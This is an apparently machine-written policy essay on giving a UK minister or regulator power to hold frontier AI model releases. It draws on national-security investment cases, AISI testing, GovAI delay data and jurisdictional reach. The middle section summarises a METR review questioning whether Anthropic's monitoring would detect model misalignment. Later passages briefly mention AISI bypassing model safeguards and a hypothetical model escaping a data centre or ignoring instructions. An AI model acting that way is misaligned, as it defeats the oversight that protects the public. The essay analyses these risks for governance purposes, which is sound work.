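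The owners challenged the order on six grounds. The most unusual was that the government had called in the deal too late. Officials had seen records of the purchase in 2022, more than six months before the government called it in in November 2023. The judges took the rare step of letting the owners' barrister cross-examine two officials. They ruled that the six-month limit had not started running in 2022, because the officials had been investigating a different Chinese company and had not realised that the earlier purchase might matter.

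A law that set a similar time limit for AI releases would raise the same problem. AISI might have a worrying test result for weeks before anyone understood what it meant, and on this reading the time limit would not start until someone did.

The judges agreed with the owners that the minister had broken the Act, which requires a final order to state the reasons for it. They found the stated reasons "largely formulaic, uninformative and by no means comprehensive". But they held that the order was still valid, because the advice McFadden had read contained adequate reasons.

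They do not appear to have appealed. Caixin's *Chinese Consortium Forced to Sell U.K. Chipmaker FTDI in National Security Crackdown* (2026) gives 7 February 2026 as the deadline for the sale.

Akin's *Challenging Final Orders Under the NSIA* raises the question in its subtitle of whether such challenges are "merely difficult, or impossible". Akin acted for LetterOne, so it has reason to be pessimistic, and two cases are too few to settle the question. Both cases involved owners with links to hostile or rival states. A judge might scrutinise an order more closely if it were made against an American developer that had cooperated with AISI for years, but nothing in either judgment suggests that the judge would prefer the developer's assessment of security to the minister's.

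### Would a court be quick enough for a developer?

LetterOne waited 23 months from the order to the judgment, and had sold Upp long before then. FTDI's owners waited almost nine months, even with an expedited hearing. At the rate METR measured in November, the time horizons of the best AI models would double more than twice in nine months. A developer that won after such a wait would gain little, because it would no longer want to sell the model.

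A company can ask the court to suspend an order while the case continues. FTDI's owners made the first such application under the Act, and the court refused it, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Divisional Court considers interim relief for first time* (2025). Suspending a hold would be reasonable for some hosted models, since the developer could withdraw the model if it lost. With open weights, a suspension would effectively decide the case in the developer's favour, because published weights cannot be recalled.

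It might be better to allow appeals to a small tribunal that has at least one technically trained member, can see secret evidence and must decide within, say, ten working days. It could reconsider the technical findings, such as whether AISI had tested the final version of the model, and leave the minister to judge how much risk the country should accept. The tribunal could release a dangerous model by mistake, but so could a minister, and at present nobody outside government could correct a faulty test in time.

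### The case for a minister

The High Court gave ministers' accountability as a reason to defer to them, and that accountability is also a reason to let them decide. In the Upp case, the Business Secretary signed the order after letters from three other Secretaries of State, and MPs could question all four. MPs would find it much harder to remove the head of a regulator than a minister over one bad decision.

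In practice, though, ministers do not stay in post long. Oliver Dowden called in the FTDI deal, and McFadden made the final order a year later, after a change of government. MPs with questions about either decision today would have to ask someone else.

The Upp case also shows why access to intelligence matters. LetterOne had been telling officials that it had thoroughly separated itself from its founders. Three days before the order, the National Crime Agency reported a letter in which LetterOne's leaders had written that the group would remain the founders' property.

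Ministers can also judge the effect on other countries, but the Act gives this a limited role. In the Upp case, the Foreign Office rated the diplomatic risk of a forced sale as low and the risk of milder conditions as medium to high, because allies might think Britain was being soft on Russia. LetterOne argued that this was irrelevant to security. Mrs Justice Farbey found that the minister had ordered the sale for security reasons, so she did not have to decide whether diplomacy alone could justify an order. Diplomacy alone almost certainly could not, because the Act requires a security risk.

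A minister probably has more freedom to refrain from acting for diplomatic reasons, because the Act permits a final order but never requires one. If holding an American AI model led American intelligence agencies to stop cooperating with Britain, the hold could damage security more than the release would. It seems right for an elected minister to make that judgement, provided the minister has to admit having made it.

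### The case against a minister

The companies ministers most want to meet are those with the most to lose from a hold. The government wants AI developers to bring data centres and jobs, and in October it negotiated with them over AISI's access to their models. Chief executives can easily raise a delayed launch with ministers at such meetings.

The Act's procedure offers some protection against private lobbying. LetterOne, whose chairman was a former trade minister, asked to meet the Business Secretary in person. Officials refused, saying a private meeting could compromise the minister's "quasi-judicial" role. A law on holds could make this a formal rule by banning private contact about a model under review and requiring ministers to publish a record of any that took place. The rule would be difficult to enforce if the minister also met the company about other matters, such as a new data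 centre.

Reynolds's department also has to attract investment, and the Upp case is mixed evidence on whether this conflict of interest matters. A minister in the business department welcomed LetterOne's money, and less than two years later the same department ordered LetterOne to sell. So a department that promotes investment can still block it, at least after a war has changed opinion. It is less certain that the department would act against a popular American product because of a test result. Giving the decision to a Cabinet Office minister would reduce the conflict and put the decision in the same department as AISI.

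Ministers are also short of time and technical knowledge. The Business Secretary decided the Upp case on the day the advice was ready, and McFadden took a week to decide the FTDI case. Neither could have checked the engineering. A minister deciding on an AI model would depend just as heavily on a summary, and might not notice if it left out an important doubt.

The best reply to this, and to the complaint about thin reasons, is to give the minister a duty to obtain and publish AISI's written advice, except for anything that could help an attacker. The advice would have to cover the test results, how confident AISI was, and what it had not had time to try. The minister could disagree, but would have to explain why in public. If this duty had existed in the FTDI case, with the NCSC or another technical body giving the advice, readers would at least have seen that officials were relying on one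 risk, not two.

Parliament would need to say what happens when a minister breaches the duty to give reasons, because the FTDI owners won their argument about inadequate reasons but got no remedy. Cancelling a hold because of a badly written notice would be reckless, but the court could order the minister to publish proper reasons within a few days and restart the developer's 28 days to challenge the hold from that date.

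However, a developer may be less open with AISI if it knows its weaknesses will be published. The Tony Blair Institute has a similar worry about turning AISI into a regulator. AISI's scientists might also word their doubts more cautiously if they knew that a minister, the developer and newspapers would read them.

### What evidence would be enough?

A final order requires a risk to exist on the balance of probabilities. This test is hard to apply when experts agree on a conclusion but disagree about how well it has been supported. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, is an example. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low.

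METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Suppose a minister considering a hold received a review like this one, although this one was not about whether to release a particular model. A minister who wanted to hold the model could point out that a low risk of catastrophe is still a risk, so the first part of the Act's test is met, and that the evidence of safety is poor. A minister who wanted to release it could say that the company and its critic both think the risk is low, so a long hold would be disproportionate. Given how far the judges deferred in the two cases so far,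 a court might well uphold either decision, so the Act's test would do very little to settle the disagreement.

Parliament could make the test more demanding by requiring the developer to show that its evidence would have revealed a serious danger if there were one. On METR's account, Anthropic's evidence would fail this test, even though METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic publishes long risk reports, so if it cannot meet the standard, most other developers probably cannot either. A law that required it might therefore hold every frontier model indefinitely.

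The Act's rising standard of proof suggests a compromise. If the developer's case for safety had gaps, the authority could hold the model for a few weeks while AISI ran the missing tests. To go further, it would need firmer evidence, such as test results showing that the model broke into well-defended networks and that AISI could get around its safeguards.

Disagreement among experts inside government should not by itself prevent a hold. The Treasury's dissent did not invalidate the FTDI order, and waiting for unanimity would give the least concerned department a veto. But the minister should have to state publicly that the experts disagreed and give the reason for preferring one view.

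METR's review also implies that a clearance based on a model's limited abilities should not carry over to a more capable version. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside experts who had read only the published version would have been too reassured. The decision-maker and at least one independent reviewer should therefore see all the evidence, even if the advice is published.

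### Minister, regulator or both

Parliament could give the decision to a minister advised by AISI, or to an independent regulator of the kind the human rights committee wanted. It could also let a regulator decide and allow a minister to overrule it on security grounds.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness | Most important safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minister advised by AISI | Answers to MPs and can weigh intelligence and foreign relations | Lobbying, and conflict with promoting growth | Published advice from AISI |
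| An independent regulator | Technical staff who do not depend on the developers' goodwill or investment | No elected person responsible, and less access to intelligence | Secret briefings and regular questioning by MPs |
| A regulator that a minister can overrule | Separates the technical finding from the political choice | Slower, and each can blame the other | A short deadline and a published decision to overrule |

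Suppose an American developer submits a model that AISI can use to break into a hardened network in half of its attempts. The developer replies that its safeguards would stop nearly all misuse, and the White House asks Britain not to interfere. A minister could weigh all this together and decide within a day. If the minister cleared the model, AISI's published advice would show that the model was dangerous without its safeguards, but the public might never learn how much the White House's request had influenced the decision.

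An independent regulator could more easily ignore the call. It could hold the model until the developer had improved the safeguards, and it would apply the same threshold to the next developer. But it would have no good way to decide whether the hold was worth a quarrel with Britain's closest ally. Judges might also defer to it less than to a minister, since it would have expertise but would not answer to voters. Recruiting staff would also take time, and the people best qualified already work for AISI or the developers.

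If the minister had a power to overrule the regulator, the regulator would publish its finding that the model crossed the threshold and hold the model. The minister could then allow its release for security reasons, such as keeping American intelligence cooperation, but would have to do so openly and against the published technical finding. A minister might still give in to pressure, but it would be obvious who had done so.

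The power could also let the minister hold a model that the regulator had cleared, for example if MI5 later learned that a terrorist group was planning to use it. Parliament could limit the minister to ordering holds, so that developers had nothing to gain from lobbying for a release. But the minister could then no longer weigh harm to diplomatic relations, which is one of the better reasons for involving a minister.

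Letting a minister decide on AISI's advice is the option closest to the Act and the quickest to set up, because the Investment Security Unit and AISI already exist. It would be a reasonable choice for a short list of models and holds of a few weeks, if the minister sat outside the business department and had to publish AISI's advice. A regulator makes more sense if Parliament wants to cover many more systems or keep models off the market for months. A minister could not read that much evidence, and a regulator would have time to build its own expertise.

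## Would a UK hold bind foreign developers?

A hold works only if the developer obeys it, and most frontier developers are American or Chinese. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, describes Britain as strong in research but says it "hosts no frontier laboratory". That is slightly harsh, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but DeepMind belongs to an American company. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A hold that bound only British-owned developers would therefore cover almost no frontier releases.

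### How far the Act reaches abroad

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* can apply to a deal between two foreign companies. Under section 7, a company formed abroad is a qualifying entity if it carries on activities in the UK or supplies goods or services to people there. Intellectual property is a qualifying asset if someone uses it in connection with either. Ministers could therefore call in the sale of an American developer with British subscribers, or the sale of its model weights.

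The duty to notify is narrower, because section 6 covers only companies that carry on specified activities in the UK. The UK government's *How the National Security and Investment Act could affect people or acquisitions* gives two examples of this test that are hard to reconcile. In one, a foreign company only exports components to Britain, so its buyer need not notify. In the other, a multinational has no presence in Britain, but a European subsidiary provides specified services to British companies, and its buyer must notify. A chatbot company serving British customers from California looks more like the second example.

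Ministers' power to control conduct abroad is also limited. Under sections 25 and 26, interim and final orders can control what someone does outside the UK only if they are a UK national, ordinarily live in the UK, are a body formed under UK law or carry on business in the UK. According to the guidance, "carrying on business" is narrower than "carrying on activities". In the guidance's example, a foreign company supplies specialist equipment and services to sensitive British sites but does nothing in Britain itself. The government does not think it could, or would want to, impose conditions on the company's sale, so it clears the deal and looks for another supplier.

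Criminal liability extends further, because under section 52 the Act's main offences apply wherever someone commits them and whatever their nationality. British prosecutors could charge an American director over something done in California, but this would achieve little if the director stayed out of Britain and the company had no property there.

OpenAI and Anthropic have London offices, so they probably carry on business in the UK. A hold that used the Act's wording could then, if read literally, forbid them to release a model in America. A minister would struggle to show that this was proportionate, and the US government would be unlikely to accept it. If a developer has no British office and sells subscriptions over the internet, the law might cover its model without clearly letting a minister give the developer orders. A new Act should therefore state that supplying a model to someone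 in the UK counts as conduct in the UK, wherever the computers are.

### Why buyers obey and developers might not

Orders under the Act work largely because the buyer wants something in Britain. *Economic Security and the NSIA 2021* (Scott, 2026) describes how, when an Indian conglomerate bought part of BT, the final order made BT set up a National Security Committee to oversee its sensitive work. Dechert reports that the parties to Exosens's purchase of Centronic had to maintain Centronic's site. A buyer cannot move BT's network abroad to escape such conditions.

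A foreign developer may want only customers from the UK, and it can do without them for a while. It can block UK users from a hosted service by checking their internet addresses and payment cards. OpenAI launched its video tool Sora in late 2024, and Fortune (2025) reported in January that people in the UK and EU still could not use it. Such a block keeps out most businesses and casual users, but a determined user can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country.

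An order is weaker still against model weights posted on a foreign website. A Chinese laboratory that gives its model away and has no staff or paying customers in Britain probably does not carry on business there, so the minister could not order it to delay the release. The minister could forbid people in Britain from downloading the weights, but officials would have no practical way to detect most downloads.

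The Act suggests that ministers could still give orders to a foreign developer's British customers. In another of the guidance's examples, the government cannot impose an order on a foreign supplier, so it requires the supplier's British customer to carry out extra checks before buying. A minister could tell British water companies not to connect a new model to their control systems, whatever its developer did.

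### Have British rules delayed models before?

Britain has never had a hold, so the nearest evidence is about the effects of other rules. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) study that Smith cited, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared releases in the EU and UK with those in America, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

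The companies delayed or withheld about 41 releases in the EU (11%) and about 27 in the UK (7%). These add up to the study's total of 68 cases if a model delayed or withheld in both markets counts twice. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training models with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the period, and regulators could not yet enforce them.

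This does not prove that regulation caused the delays. The researchers call their attributions tentative, and a company has good reason to publicly blame a regulator rather than its own unfinished product. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, was less cautious in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), where he said that European regulation had "led" companies to delay or withhold models.

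The EU had more delays than Britain, which gives some support to the regulatory explanation. Their data protection laws are similar, but GovAI thinks EU regulators caused more delays by enforcing the rules more aggressively and taking longer to clarify them. Meta's behaviour fits this. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Meta blamed data protection, particularly requests from the Irish regulator, when it held back AI upgrades in Europe in June 2024. It later resumed training on British users' data, which the UK regulator monitored but did not order it to stop. Regulation probably caused many of the delays, and regulators' conduct seems to have mattered as well as the text of the law.

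The study is a poor guide to how much a hold would delay releases, though. A hold would apply mainly to the most capable models, and British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of models' abilities. Delays had also become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the UK or EU. By then GovAI thought that American national security concerns might be a greater barrier than European regulation. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

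### Would compulsion cost AISI its access?

American policy also interrupted AISI's testing. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

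The administration then changed its mind, The Straits Times reported on 12 October (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and concludes that AISI can no longer take its access for granted.

AISI therefore lost access for a time even though no British law had provoked the developers, so keeping the arrangement voluntary does not guarantee access. But a hold could have made the same episode worse for British users. If British law had required 30 working days of testing and AISI had received the September models on 12 October, British users would have waited more than eight weeks after the American launch, nearly three of them because of a decision in Washington.

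Constantin reports that officials fear a new regulator would cost AISI its early access. That fear is reasonable, but developers benefit from AISI's work too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and a developer would rather hear about those from AISI than from an attacker. No leading developer appears to have publicly threatened to leave Britain over compulsory testing. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous releases, though this does not commit Anthropic to accepting a British decision. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had answered Kelly's questions about the September request when the article appeared, so it is hard to tell how willingly they complied.

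A less obvious danger is that a hold could delay AISI's access to models. At present AISI can often test a model before anyone outside the developer uses it. A hold would give AISI a legal right to the model but would apply only to the British release, so a developer could launch in America and not send AISI the model until the same day.

Parliament could reduce this problem by starting the clock when AISI receives a testable version. A developer that shared its model six weeks before the American launch could then launch in Britain on the same day as everywhere else, as long as it made no major changes in the meantime.

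### Terms for selling in Britain

Reynolds fears losing the models altogether, but Byrne replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. It already does so for foreign cars and medicines. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, accepts that frontier models are powerful enough to need rules of their own. But it warns that Britain is a limited market, and that companies may leave if Britain demands things they do not already do elsewhere. A hold that no other country had adopted would be such a demand. The paper recommends staying close to EU requirements and existing international commitments.

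Leaving would cost a developer much more than waiting. A developer that waits six weeks loses some early sales of one model but can keep selling its older ones, whereas one that leaves loses all its British revenue. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large needs customers, though it also has good reason to resent a delay. Developers therefore seem more likely to launch late in Britain than to leave, at least if the wait is short and predictable.

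British law might also change what developers do elsewhere. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "London Effect". If AISI made a developer fix a weakness in its safeguards before its British launch, the developer would probably use the same fix everywhere, because maintaining two versions is a nuisance. The effect would be weak for the hold itself, since a developer gains nothing by delaying its American release too.

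Caputo and colleagues also suggest applying the law to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. That would cover a foreign developer of open-weight models with no British customers, but it would not make the developer comply. They propose offering such developers free evaluations and safety certification. A careful developer might accept, but one that expected to fail would have little reason to.

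They also suggest relying on foreign regulators' assurances where these are credible. Britain could shorten a hold if American officials had already tested the model and shared their results. This would reduce the burden on developers, but AISI would still need to check anything the Americans had not tested, such as the risk to British infrastructure.

### Six weeks without a model

Suppose an American developer releases a hosted model worldwide on Monday 6 September 2027, but Britain holds it for 30 working days, so British customers can't buy it until 18 October. The model is much better than its predecessor at breaking into networks and answering questions about pathogens. AISI receives it on launch day and finds a way around its safeguards in the third week. In the fifth week the developer fixes the weakness for all its customers.

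A hold would reduce some risks in Britain. Until the developer fixes the weakness, people who lack the skill or patience to disguise their location cannot use the model. They might include a teenager tempted to attack a school's network, or someone planning a poisoning. British companies also cannot connect the model to their own systems while testers are still learning how it behaves, so if it tends to ignore instructions, the first accidents will probably happen in other countries.

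The hold hardly changes the risk of attack from abroad. Suppose 50 criminal groups would use the model against British organisations, and five of them are in Britain. If three of those five use a VPN, the hold stops two groups out of 50. It also does nothing to stop someone abroad from making a contagious pathogen in the first month, or a model from escaping from a data centre in Virginia. AISI's discovery does reduce the danger from misuse everywhere once the developer acts on it, but that benefit comes from the testing, and voluntary testing before the launch could have produced it sooner.

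During a hold, British defenders would have to search their systems with an older model while foreign attackers used the new one. How much this matters depends on whether the code they are defending is public. Smith cites a flaw found with OpenAI's tools in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's code is public, so researchers abroad could find a flaw like that during a British hold, and British websites could install the fix. But nobody abroad is likely to check a hospital's private booking software. The hospital or its contractor would need the model to do that, and would have to wait six weeks for it.

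Exempting vetted defenders from the hold would recover much of this loss. But the authority would struggle to vet thousands of small suppliers within six weeks, and an attacker can reach a hospital through one of them.

If the developer instead published the weights on 6 September from a server abroad, people in Britain could have copies by that evening. Criminals would ignore the hold while careful British companies obeyed it, so for the next six weeks it would mostly restrain defenders. The authority should be able to lift the hold as soon as the weights are public. The authority could still stop power companies and hospitals from connecting the model to critical systems until AISI had tested it.
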